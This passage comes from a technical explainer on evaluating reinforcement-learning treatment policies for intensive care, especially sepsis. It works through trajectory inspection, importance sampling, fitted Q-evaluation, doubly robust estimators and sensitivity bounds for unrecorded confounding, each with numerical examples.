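Ji and colleagues uncovered several of these artefacts in their copy of the AI Clinician by reading individual cases. They used the system's model of how patients move between states to predict a patient's course under the learned policy, four hours at a time. They then compared these predictions with the patient's real course and clinical notes, a method they call *trajectory inspection*. They picked cases in which the policy's treatment was much more aggressive than the clinicians', or in which the model predicted a much better outcome than the patient had.

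One patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay, clinicians had nearly or completely stopped her fluids and vasopressors, and later gave her diuretics to remove excess fluid. The policy recommended restarting both treatments, although an X-ray had already shown signs of fluid in her lungs. In two of five predicted courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor. No clinician would expect that, since patients have to come off these drugs and be observed before they leave.

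The second patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour. Twelve days after his recorded course ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. The model had no information about the cancer, and it predicted that he would survive for at least 90 days in all five courses, two of which ended after four hours. The filter for comfort care had not removed him, because he died long after the 24 hours it covers.

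Because two cases are weak evidence, Ji and colleagues looked for the same oddities in the whole dataset. The early discharges came partly from the code, which cuts each record off after 20 steps and adds a final move to "survived" or "died", even if the patient is still in intensive care.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that every patient stays in the same state for all 20 steps and is still there when the record stops. The data then contain 19 moves back to the same state for every move to a final outcome. The model is given the patient's state but not how long the patient has been there, so it estimates a 5% chance that the stay ends at each step. It will predict that 26% of patients leave or die within the first 24 hours, although none did.

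Discharge on vasopressors was also common. The table covers treatment courses that patients survived, and a large dose is one in the upper half of all non-zero doses.

| Courses ending in survival | On a vasopressor at the end | On a large dose at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real patients who left within the 20 steps | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Real patients whose records the code cut off | 10.3% | 5.6% |
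| Predicted under the learned policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The AI Clinician's four-hour time steps may explain the first row. It records the highest vasopressor dose in each step, so a patient who came off the drug early in a step and left at the end of it counts as leaving on the drug. The data then include a few patients who got a vasopressor and went straight to the +100 reward, and the algorithm recommends the same combination for others.

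The treatment recommended for the bypass patient was 848 mL of fluid and a moderate vasopressor dose. Clinicians had given it only six times to patients in her state, just above the AI Clinician's minimum of five, and all six patients survived. The most common treatment was about 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients who got it survived. If both treatments were equally good, there would still be a 60% chance that all six patients survived.

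There were other cases like this. In the 100 states where clinicians had used the recommended action least, they had chosen it 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state. Clinicians' most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87. A stricter filter would have blocked most of these recommendations, but it would not have corrected the artificial discharges, which also affect common actions.

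Trajectory inspection has limits too. It needs a model that predicts the patient's next state, which Q-learning alone does not provide. It also relies on clinicians to recognise wrong predictions, and they can be mistaken, as they were about beta-blockers. Because the method selects cases where the policy departs from practice or is predicted to achieve a much better result, it is unlikely to reveal a harmful treatment that clinicians use and the policy also recommends, such as large ventilator breaths before 2000.

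## Estimating the value of a policy that nobody followed

Ji and colleagues judged the AI Clinician by reading predicted courses of treatment one at a time. Most researchers instead report a single number, the learned policy's estimated value. *Off-policy evaluation* is the task of estimating this value from records of treatment that the policy did not choose. Even without hidden confounding, the task is hard because clinicians treated very few patients the way the policy recommends.

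### Reweighting the recorded patients

*Importance sampling* counts patients more heavily if the learned policy would have been likely to treat them as the clinicians did. A patient's importance weight is the probability of their recorded actions under the learned policy π, divided by the probability under the behaviour policy π_b:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

The product runs over all of the patient's steps. With G for a patient's total reward and n for the number of patients, the estimated value is

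V_IS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

In the earlier example of 200 patients in one state, clinicians gave 78 (39%) a low dose, and 60 of the 78 survived. To evaluate a policy that gives everyone a low dose, we weight each of the 78 by 1/0.39, or 2.56, and everyone else by zero. Estimated survival is then 60 × 2.56 / 200, or 77%.

If the behaviour probabilities are right and positivity holds, this estimate is correct on average. But when treatment has several steps and the policy recommends a single action in each state, a patient counts only if clinicians chose the recommended action every time. If clinicians choose that action half the time, only about 4 of 4,000 patients (0.5¹⁰) would match the policy over ten steps.

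| Chance of a match at each step | Expected full matches among 4,000 patients, 10 steps | 18 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 113 | 7 |
| 90% | 1,395 | 600 |

Shorter time steps keep events in order, but Sun and Tang point out that they also make records longer and the estimate noisier. Splitting 72 hours into one-hour steps creates 72 points at which the clinician's treatment can differ from the policy's. Even with a 90% chance of a match at each step, only about 2 of 4,000 patients would match throughout. The chance of a match at each step may be higher when steps are short, though, because clinicians often leave a dose unchanged from one hour to the next.

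In the ten-step example, each matching patient has a weight of 1,024. If six patients happened to match instead of four, and all six survived, estimated survival would be 6 × 1,024 / 4,000, or 154%. Gottesman and colleagues saw errors of this kind in their 2018 sepsis study, where a policy's true value had to lie between −100 and +100 but their unweighted estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

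*Weighted importance sampling* (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V_WIS = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

A weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate can't fall outside the range of the recorded outcomes, but it can be badly wrong within that range. If the policy's true survival rate is 80% and only four patients were treated as it recommends, there is a 41% chance that all four survived, which would make the estimate 100%. WIS is also biased in small samples. Gottesman and colleagues warn that when the unweighted estimates are erratic, researchers should be wary of the weighted ones too.

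*Per-decision* importance sampling uses the fact that later treatment can't affect an earlier reward. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

V_PDIS = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ wᵢ,₀:ₜ rᵢ,ₜ

Per-decision importance sampling helps in diabetes, where each glucose reading can produce a reward. When the only reward comes at the end, as in the AI Clinician, it gives the same unweighted estimate as ordinary importance sampling, because every ratio applies to that reward. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a weighted version for intensive care patients, normalising the weights separately at each step.

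### How many patients are left

The effective sample size summarises how unequal the weights are:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 99, the effective sample size is about 4. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses effective sample size to detect near-violations of positivity, where clinicians very rarely take an action that the policy requires.

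In Gottesman and colleagues' classic demonstration, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter record contains fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's.

They then evaluated a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action in each state. No other policy with one action per state could be closer to practice, yet only 167 patients received the policy's action at every step, with stays averaging six steps. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but they are counts of non-zero weights. The formula above gives the same number or a smaller one.

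Later studies have had the same problem. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) learned a policy for dosing a sedative that may protect intensive care patients from acute confusion. The effective sample size was 3.3 for the 2,531 admissions they used to develop the policy, and 8.0 for 274 admissions to a hospital in another country.

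A policy close to current practice leaves far more usable data. *DOLCE* (2025) evaluated a rule that makes a vasopressor gradually more likely as blood pressure falls and heart rate rises, with a 50% chance at a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg and a heart rate of 110. The effective sample size was 13,676 out of 16,043. Reweighting gave a value of 0.954, and an outcome model and a combination of the two methods both gave 0.953, so the choice of method made little difference.

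Researchers often *soften* a policy to keep more patients. Sun and Tang evaluate a version that follows the recommendation 90% of the time and copies the clinicians' probabilities the other 10%:

π_soft(a | s) = 0.9 · 1[a = a*] + 0.1 · π_b(a | s)

Here a* is the recommended action. In the ten-step example, softening raises the effective sample size from about 4 to about 11. But the estimate is now for a different policy, which departs from the recommendations at least once for 40% of patients. Sun and Tang also cap the largest weights, which reduces noise but introduces bias.

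### Why never treating looked best

When Gottesman and colleagues estimated policy values with the weighted per-decision method, the policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors had the highest estimate. The only patients whose records match this policy are those who received neither treatment, and such patients are usually not very ill.

In principle, the weights correct for this. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and 200 are severely ill, and the charts record which. Clinicians withhold treatment from 60% of the mildly ill and 1% of the severely ill. We would expect to find two untreated patients among the severely ill, each with a weight of 100, so together they would represent all 200.

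However, there is a 13% chance that the records contain no untreated patient who was severely ill. The estimate then comes entirely from the 480 untreated patients who were mildly ill. If 5% of them died, the estimated mortality under never treating is 5%. If 80% of the severely ill would die without treatment, the true mortality is 20%. With more steps, untreated severely ill patients become even rarer, because clinicians would have to withhold treatment from them every time.

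### U-shaped curves

Researchers sometimes use a simpler check, plotting mortality against the gap between the dose a patient got and the dose the policy recommends. If the plot is U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero, they take this as evidence that the recommended dose is best. The AI Clinician paper offered this kind of evidence.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the plot for their learned policy, for a policy that picked doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. All three were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

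For the policy of never treating, the gap is the dose the patient got. The curve rises because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. The other two policies produced much the same curve because of how researchers code doses. In the AI Clinician's coding, four of the five fluid levels lie at or below 530 mL, and the top level has no upper limit. If a patient got 3,000 mL, the gap is between about 2,500 and 3,000 mL whichever of the four lower levels the policy recommends, so the recommendation makes little difference to the plot unless it is the top level.

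Levels of equal width would avoid this, but nearly all patients would fall into the lowest few levels, leaving very little data on the sickest. Gottesman and colleagues advise against the method altogether.

### Predicting outcomes instead of reweighting them

Other methods use a model to predict what would happen under the policy, so they don't need patients who match it. A *model-based* estimate starts from transition counts like those in the AI Clinician:

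p(s′ | s, a) = count(s, a, s′) / count(s, a)

Researchers then use a model to simulate patients under the learned policy and average their rewards. These estimates vary less than reweighted ones, but any mistake in the model carries over to the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues got a value of about 70 for their learned policy this way, compared with about 30 for clinicians. With their discount of 5% per step, a policy that saved every patient would score about 51 over a typical 13-step stay. A score of 70 would require every patient to survive and leave after about seven steps.

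Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) skips the simulation and estimates future reward directly. It starts with an arbitrary Q and repeatedly fits a new one to the targets

r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′)

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) estimates the policy's value as the average of Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) over patients' initial states. Q-learning takes a maximum over next actions, which favors overestimates. FQE avoids this by averaging over the actions the policy would choose. But the learned policy already favors actions with high estimates, so if FQE uses the same patients, or a similar network that extrapolates in the same way, it can repeat the overestimates.

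Lee and colleagues reported both FQE and WIS for their sedative policy. The table gives their estimates with 95% intervals, and higher is better.

| Admissions | Method | Clinicians | Learned policy | Random doses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,531 | FQE | −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.03) | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.15) |
| 2,531 | WIS | 0.28 (0.25 to 0.31) | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) | −0.11 (−0.42 to −0.03) |
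| 274 | FQE | −0.44 (−0.47 to −0.40) | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) | −0.54 (−0.58 to −0.50) |
| 274 | WIS | −0.25 (−0.36 to −0.14) | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) | −0.23 (−0.77 to −0.02) |

In the larger group, FQE estimated a much higher value for the learned policy than for the clinicians' policy, while WIS estimated a lower one, with an interval too wide to show which policy was better. FQE also gave random doses a higher value than the clinicians' own, which is hard to believe.

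The clinicians' column provides a check that needs no counterfactual outcomes. When the policy being evaluated is the clinicians' own, every weight should be 1, and WIS should give roughly their patients' average result. That average was 0.28, and it ranged only from 0.27 to 0.29 across five subsets of the data. FQE's estimates for the same subsets ranged from −0.57 to 0.44. Overall, FQE was off by about 0.33, three-quarters of the 0.44 gain it estimated for the learned policy. Its narrow intervals reflect only chance variation, so they don't account for errors of this kind.

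Lee and colleagues present the result in the 274 outside admissions as a strength because both methods favoured the learned policy there. An effective sample size of eight is too small to support this claim, though they do say in their abstract that the policy needs further off-policy evaluation.

### Combining weights and predictions

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with a model's prediction and corrects it with what happened to the patient. With ρₜ for the ratio π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ) at a single step, and Q̂ and V̂ for the model's predictions, the estimate for one patient works backwards from the last step:

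V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γ V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The bracket is the difference between the patient's result and the model's prediction. If the behaviour probabilities are right, the correction removes the model's error on average. If the model is right, the correction averages zero even when the probabilities are wrong. The estimate is therefore sound in large samples if either the probabilities or the model is right.

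In hospital data, the weights and the outcome model are often both wrong, and large weights then magnify the model's errors. When Gottesman and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimator, their learned policy looked better than the clinicians' policy. The advantage disappeared when they used weights alone, so it may have arisen because the model overestimated the learned policy's value.

The method is nevertheless standard. *DeepEN* (2025), which learned a policy for tube-feeding intensive care patients, combines it with FQE because importance sampling alone is unstable. The paper then translates the estimated values into clinical outcomes using the relationship observed under the clinicians' policy, which assumes that the relationship would also hold under the new policy.

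*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its policy beat an estimate of the clinicians' policy by 0.214 on a doubly robust measure, and that fitted Q evaluation (FQE) gave a consistent result. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because a doubly robust estimate also contains a model of future reward and can share FQE's errors.

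Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, try to reduce the noise with a formula that compares each predicted value with the average of the predictions up to that step. They accept some bias in exchange for less variance. The formula still multiplies everything by the cumulative weight, so a patient whose treatment departs from the policy contributes nothing from the first mismatch onwards.

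### Actions with no records

The problems so far arise when the records contain few patients who match the policy. If a policy uses an action that clinicians never took, part of its value cannot be estimated at all.

Consider a single decision. A policy gives 30% of patients a drug that appears nowhere in the records, and the other 70% get treatments that do. Adding up over the recorded actions, the average weight is

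Σ_a π_b(a) · π(a) / π_b(a) = Σ_a π(a) = 0.7

Suppose a policy would give 70% of patients treatments that appear in the records, and 80% of those patients would survive. It would give the other 30% a drug that doesn't appear in the records. If everyone on that drug died, overall survival would be 0.7 × 80% = 56%. If they all survived, it would be 56% + 30% = 86%. The data are consistent with any survival rate in that range.

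Ordinary importance sampling assigns the missing 30% a reward of zero, so its estimate depends on what zero means on the reward scale.

| Reward for survival / death | Estimated value | Survival rate that this implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / 0 | 0.56 | 56% |
| 100 / −100 | 42 | 71% |
| 0 / −1 | −0.14 | 86% |

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) gives 80% however the outcome is scaled. Dividing by the sum of the weights is equivalent to assuming that patients on the unrecorded drug would do as well as everyone else, and the estimate doesn't show that the weights average only 0.7.

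FQE fills the gap by extrapolating. If its network predicts 95% survival on the unrecorded drug, the overall estimate is 84.5%, and if the network predicts 60%, the estimate is 74%. No patient's outcome can correct the prediction. A doubly robust estimate has the same weakness because its correction uses only recorded actions, which leaves the prediction for the unrecorded drug unchanged.

The effective sample size does not reveal the gap either. Suppose clinicians gave two treatments equally often, and the policy gives each to 35% of patients and the unrecorded drug to the other 30%. Every patient in the records then has a weight of 0.7. Since the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the full number of patients.

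It is therefore worth checking whether the weights average about 1 before normalising them, but this check becomes unreliable with many steps. In the ten-step example, with about four matching patients at a weight of 1,024 each, the average could easily be 0.5 or 1.5 by chance.

Small gaps in the records also add up over a course of treatment. If a policy chooses an unrecorded action 3% of the time at each of 18 steps, 42% of patients will get at least one. Even if we knew the exact survival rate of the other 58%, overall survival could lie anywhere in a range 42 percentage points wide. Pei and colleagues' policy chooses among treatments proposed by a language model that they trained to imitate clinicians. They acknowledge that the records still might not cover every action the policy selects.

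### Testing the evaluators

Researchers usually have many policies to choose from, and these can recommend very different treatments. When Gottesman and colleagues reran their clustering of patients from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. Researchers have to choose among such policies by evaluating them, so it is useful to know which evaluation method ranks them best.

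In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) used a sepsis simulator that let them calculate each policy's true value. Simulated patients had four vital signs and might have diabetes, and treatment could be any of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. They trained 96 policies with different settings, estimated each one's value from 10,000 simulated records, and repeated the experiment ten times. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that an estimation method put the policies in exactly the right order.

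| Method | Average rank correlation with true value |
| --- | --- |
| FQE | 0.89 |
| WIS | 0.74 |
| Model-based | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | 0.64 |

FQE ranked the policies best, and combining it with weights made the ranking worse. The learning algorithm's own value estimates were much less useful, with a correlation below 0.3. But FQE was slow because it requires a new set of regressions for each policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using WIS to shortlist policies and FQE to choose among them. With a shortlist of 24 policies, this did at least as well as FQE alone.

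A method could rank all 96 policies correctly but get their values wrong, and so be wrong about whether the best one beats the clinicians. In the simulator, the model-based method scored almost every policy close to zero, which was too low, whereas Gottesman and colleagues' model-based estimate was much too high.

The experiment was also an easier test for FQE than hospital data would be. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random, so each of the eight options had a 12.5% chance in every state. In a further test, Tang and Wiens simulated clinicians who chose nearly optimal treatments but picked at random 10% of the time. Policy selection got slightly worse, although every option still had a chance of at least about 1%. Neither test required FQE to estimate the value of an action that clinicians would never take. Tang and Wiens acknowledge that they generated data with enough exploration,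 and that the simulator has no missing or noisy measurements.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used real sepsis records from MIMIC-III, where the true value of each policy is unknown. They ran 17,550 evaluations across ten policies, nine measures, 13 groups of patients, three rewards and five random seeds. Five of the policies were naive and no one would want to use them, such as giving random doses or giving everyone the maximum dose. If one of these appears to beat the clinicians, something is probably wrong with the evaluation.

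The table shows some of their results for a reward based on NEWS2, a warning score calculated from vital signs. Values closer to zero are better. DQN is plain Q-learning with a neural network.

| Policy | WIS | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Never treat | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Always the maximum dose | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
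| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |

The clinicians' patients actually averaged −4.39. On WIS, random doses scored better than the clinicians, and another naive policy, which Luo and colleagues call "weight", scored best, at −3.78. On the doubly robust measure, giving everyone the maximum dose ranked second to DQN. If the doubly robust values are on the same scale as the clinicians' −4.39, they imply that every policy, including never treating anyone, would be far better than current care.

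BCQ, which allows only common actions, scored almost the same on both measures as a policy of never treating, and its doses differed from the clinicians' by about as much. It may have learned to give most patients nothing. DQN, which has no such restriction, scored best or nearly best on both measures, although its choices rarely matched the clinicians'.

The results also depended on the reward. DQN won most often with the NEWS2 reward and CQL with a reward for survival. With a reward based on SOFA scores, the reinforcement learning policies won less often than a model trained only to imitate clinicians.

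Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to the behaviour policy. A patient has a large weight when the estimated probability of their treatment is small, and the behaviour model in Luo's study made its largest errors on small probabilities. The largest weights are therefore often the least accurate. In Rhee's stroke study the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, so for at least one of that patient's two decisions, its behaviour model must have assigned a probability below 1 in 30 million to the treatment the patient received.

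Luo and colleagues calibrated the model to improve its probabilities, but the weights became even more extreme. Sun and Tang estimated the behaviour policy from similar patients. A neural network gave a low effective sample size, so they report evaluations only with the similar-patients version. They had checked that model's accuracy and calibration, but a model that smooths over rare decisions can still raise the effective sample size without adding evidence.

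Comparing naive policies with clinicians is a good test of an evaluation method when the naive policy is random or extreme. The test could mislead when the policy only leaves out a common drug. Never prescribing encainide or flecainide after a heart attack would have been better than what clinicians did in the 1980s, so an evaluation that scored that policy higher would have been correct.

### What a restriction to common actions achieves

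Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to consider only actions with enough data and only policies similar to what clinicians do. They also suggest policies that assign probability to several actions, so that a clinician could choose among them.

This advice makes estimates more precise. Suppose clinicians treat half of the patients in every state, and the records contain 4,000 patients with 18 steps each. On average, only 0.02 patients would match a policy of treating everyone at every step. A policy that treats 60% at each step would have an effective sample size of about 2,000. Restricting a policy to recorded actions also removes the unsupported share, so FQE extrapolates fewer values.

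Setting a minimum probability for each action does not guarantee a precise estimate. SODA-RL's mask, at its middle setting, allows actions that clinicians chose just over 3% of the time. Each such choice multiplies a patient's weight by up to 33, and three in a row multiply it by up to 37,000. The estimate is precise over many steps only if the policy stays close to the clinicians' probabilities throughout, which also limits how much the policy can improve on the clinicians' decisions.

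A dangerous policy can have a more precise estimate than a safer one if clinicians followed it more often. In the ventilator example, clinicians gave large breaths to 9,800 of 10,000 patients. An evaluation of large breaths for everyone would use all 9,800 patients and estimate mortality at 39.8%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. An evaluation of small breaths, the safer policy, would use only 200 patients and have a margin of about six points. A researcher who preferred policies with a large effective sample size would therefore favour the more dangerous one.

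A precise estimate can also be wrong if the charts omit a cause of both treatment and outcome. In the earlier example of the drug that helps everyone, a policy of withholding it from all 1,000 patients would look well supported, with weights that average 1 and an effective sample size of 500. Its estimated mortality would still be 12 percentage points too low.

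## Bounding the error from causes that were not recorded

Researchers who report a single estimate of a policy's value assume that the charts record everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If they can't defend that assumption, they can instead report a range of values and how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to produce that range.

### What the records establish without further assumptions

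In the example of the drug that helps everyone, 210 of the 500 treated patients died, and 140 of the 500 untreated patients died. Mortality if everyone got the drug also depends on how the 500 untreated patients would have fared on it, which we can't learn from the records. If all 500 had survived, 210 of the 1,000 patients would have died, or 21%. If all 500 had died, the total would be 710, or 71%. By the same reasoning, mortality would be between 14% and 64% if nobody got the drug.

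The drug could therefore prevent up to 43 deaths per 100 patients or cause up to 57. With two treatments and no further assumptions, this interval is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, so it cannot show which treatment is better. Data from a million such patients would not narrow it, because half of them would still have no observed outcome on the drug.

Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1990. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) notes that they need no strong assumptions but can be very conservative. Narrower bounds require an assumption about how much clinicians relied on information they did not record.

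### Limiting the influence of a hidden cause

The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan proposed in 2006, sets a limit on that reliance. Let u be whatever the clinician knew and the chart omits. The model assumes that knowing u changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ:

1/Λ ≤ [ π_b(a | s, u) / (1 − π_b(a | s, u)) ] ÷ [ π_b(a | s) / (1 − π_b(a | s)) ] ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, clinicians used no information beyond the chart. In the drug example, clinicians treated half of all patients (odds of 1), 80% of the severely ill (odds of 4) and 20% of the mildly ill (odds of 1/4). The odds for each group differ from the overall odds by a factor of 4, so the true Λ is 4.

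If we knew u, we could correct the records by weighting each patient who got action a by π_b(a | s) / π_b(a | s, u). Each severely ill treated patient would have a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each mildly ill treated patient a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 200 deaths among the severely ill and the 10 among the mildly ill would then count as 125 + 25 = 150 deaths out of 500 patients, which is the correct 30%.

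We don't know u, but the model limits the weights. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, give the limits as

π_b(a | s) + (1 − π_b(a | s)) / Λ ≤ weight ≤ π_b(a | s) + Λ · (1 − π_b(a | s))

The weights must also average 1 among the patients who got the action, because those patients have to represent the whole population. Without this condition, we could give every death a weight of 2.5 and conclude that 105% of treated patients would die.

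With Λ = 1.5 and a treatment probability of one half, weights must lie between 0.833 and 1.25. The lowest possible mortality if everyone is treated is 0.42 × 0.833 = 35%, reached by giving every treated patient who died the smallest weight. The treated survivors then need an average weight of 0.65/0.58 = 1.12, which is allowed. The highest possible mortality if nobody is treated is 0.28 × 1.25 = 35%, reached by giving every untreated patient who died the largest weight. The two ranges now meet at 35%, so the true harm could be zero rather than the apparent 14 deaths per 100 patients.

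With Λ = 4, weights must lie between 0.625 and 2.5. If everyone is treated, mortality is lowest when the patients who died get the smallest weight (0.42 × 0.625 = 26.25%) and highest when the survivors get it (1 − 0.58 × 0.625 = 63.75%). If nobody is treated, the limits are 0.28 × 0.625 = 17.5% and 1 − 0.72 × 0.625 = 55%.

| Λ | Mortality if everyone gets the drug | Mortality if nobody does | Deaths caused (+) or prevented (−) per 100 |
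| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42% | 28% | +14 |
| 1.5 | 35% to 51.7% | 23.3% to 35% | 0 to +28.3 |
| 2 | 31.5% to 56.5% | 21% to 42% | −10.5 to +35.5 |
| 4 | 26.25% to 63.75% | 17.5% to 55% | −28.75 to +46.25 |
| No limit | 21% to 71% | 14% to 64% | −43 to +57 |

The true values, 30% and 40%, lie inside the ranges for Λ = 4, but those ranges are nearly as wide as the ranges calculated without any assumptions.

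The ranges are wide partly because the model restricts only the link between the hidden cause and treatment, whereas an E-value also depends on the link between the hidden cause and the outcome. Suppose that half the patients have a 70% risk of death, the other half have no risk, and the drug has no effect. If clinicians treat 60% of the first half and 40% of the second, 210 treated and 140 untreated patients will die, as in the records. This case makes the two ranges touch at Λ = 1.5. The model allows it, although a doctor might well call it implausible because few hidden causes divide patients so sharply.

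### What a worst-case rule recommends

Some methods use these ranges to choose the treatment whose worst possible result is best. In the drug example with Λ = 4, the worst case is 63.75% mortality with the drug and 55% without it, so the rule withholds the drug from everyone, as ordinary Q-learning did, and 40% of patients die.

Comparing policies with the clinicians' results works better here. We know that 35% of patients died under the clinicians, because that is a plain average of what happened. Withholding the drug from everyone is certain to lower the death rate only if Λ is below 1.5. If we can't rule out larger values, we should leave the decision to the clinicians, which in this example saves five lives per 100 patients.

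The worst-case rule also favours common treatments. In the earlier ventilator example, 9,800 of 10,000 patients got large breaths and 39.8% of them died. The other 200 got small breaths and 31% of them died. No relevant cause went unrecorded, but an analyst could not know that. With Λ = 2, mortality if everyone got large breaths is between 39.4% and 40.4%, a narrow range because only 200 patients' outcomes under large breaths are missing. If everyone got small breaths, it is between 15.8% and 61.4%. The rule picks large breaths for any Λ above about 1.3.

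*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when its range is narrow and collecting more data that can resolve the confounding when the range is wide. For small breaths, collecting such data would mean running a trial.

### When hidden causes affect every decision

Hidden causes lead to larger errors when treatment has several steps. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) measures the strength of a hidden cause with a factor Γ. This factor compares the odds of treatment under two values of the hidden cause, whereas Λ compares the odds under one value with the average odds. In the drug example, Γ is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16.

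A treatment that does nothing illustrates the problem. Suppose half the patients will survive and half will die, whether or not they are treated, and clinicians can partly tell which. With Γ = 2, they give the drug at each step to 58.6% of the future survivors and 41.4% of the others. The difference at each step is modest, but a patient who got the drug at every step is much more likely to be a survivor.

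| Number of steps | Survival among patients always treated | Survival among patients never treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59% | 41% |
| 5 | 85% | 15% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

True survival is 50% in every row. Over an 18-step sepsis record, a useless drug would look like a near-perfect cure, and a valid interval would have to include both possibilities. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that an evaluation is almost always open to question if hidden causes may affect every decision.

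They therefore study a narrower case, in which a hidden cause affects one known decision and clinicians base all the others on recorded information. They bound the policy's value by searching for the worst distribution of unseen outcomes that Γ allows. This search reduces to an ordinary regression problem, except that errors in one direction are penalized more than errors in the other. They compare this bound with a naive one that multiplies good outcomes by 1/Γ and bad ones by Γ, without requiring the weights to average 1.

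Both bounds were tested on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, with treatment lasting up to five steps. Two of the policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step, and giving them was in fact better. The simulated clinicians gave antibiotics more often to patients who were about to improve, so ordinary evaluation overestimated the benefit.

When the true Γ was 5, the new bounds ranked the two policies correctly for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the naive bounds did so only up to 1.75. Namkoong and colleagues call this limit the *design sensitivity*. It is easier to discuss with clinicians than an interval, because they can ask whether a hidden cause that strong is believable.

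A second experiment simulated children with autism who spoke very little. One policy started with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks if progress was slow, and the other used the device from the start. The simulated clinicians gave the device at week 12 to children they expected to benefit. When the therapy-first policy was actually worse, ordinary evaluation still ranked it higher, but the bounds at Γ = 2 correctly showed that this advantage might not be real. When the therapy-first policy was better, the bounds confirmed its advantage for values of Γ up to 4.2.

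These results depend on the assumption that hidden causes affect only one decision. For sepsis, Namkoong and colleagues base this assumption on a conversation with an emergency physician and on the view that teams follow standard protocols after the first treatment. One hidden cause they mention is undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay antibiotics. But a doctor who came to suspect heart failure would also give less fluid for the rest of the stay, so it would affect later decisions too. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few patients matched the policy for reliable estimates, so the method would probably work poorly on an 18-step record even if the assumption held.

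### Carrying the worst case backwards

Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow a hidden cause at every step but assume that it is *memoryless*, meaning that, given the recorded state, each step's hidden cause doesn't depend on earlier ones. A brief spell of confusion that the nurse doesn't chart might meet this assumption, but frailty would not, because it persists from one step to the next.

Their method, robust fitted Q-evaluation, works like fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) but replaces the average target for each state and action with the lowest average that Λ allows, which has a simple form:

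worst-case value = α · (average target) + (1 − α) · (average of the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of targets)

Here α is the smallest allowed weight. For the treated patients in the drug example with Λ = 4, α is 0.625, and the worst fifth of outcomes are all deaths. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the worst-case value is 0.625 × 0.58 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.3625, or 36.25% survival, which matches the 63.75% mortality in the table. The method then uses these worst-case values as targets for the previous step. It can also learn a policy by choosing the action with the highest worst-case value at each step.

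The resulting bound is exact when there are two actions. It remains valid with more, such as the 25 dose combinations in sepsis, but may be wider than necessary.

How much this caution changes the estimates depends mainly on the length of treatment. In a simplified model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that the gap between ordinary and worst-case values grows only with the logarithm of Λ. The gap grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps if disturbances in the patient's condition die out, but it can grow exponentially if they get larger over time, as one might expect in uncontrolled shock.

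Large values of Λ also make the bound harder to estimate, because the bound then depends on the few worst outcomes. In a simulation with four steps, the average squared error was 0.41 at Λ = 2 and 2.69 at Λ = 15. Without the statistical correction used for these estimates, the error at Λ = 15 was 433.

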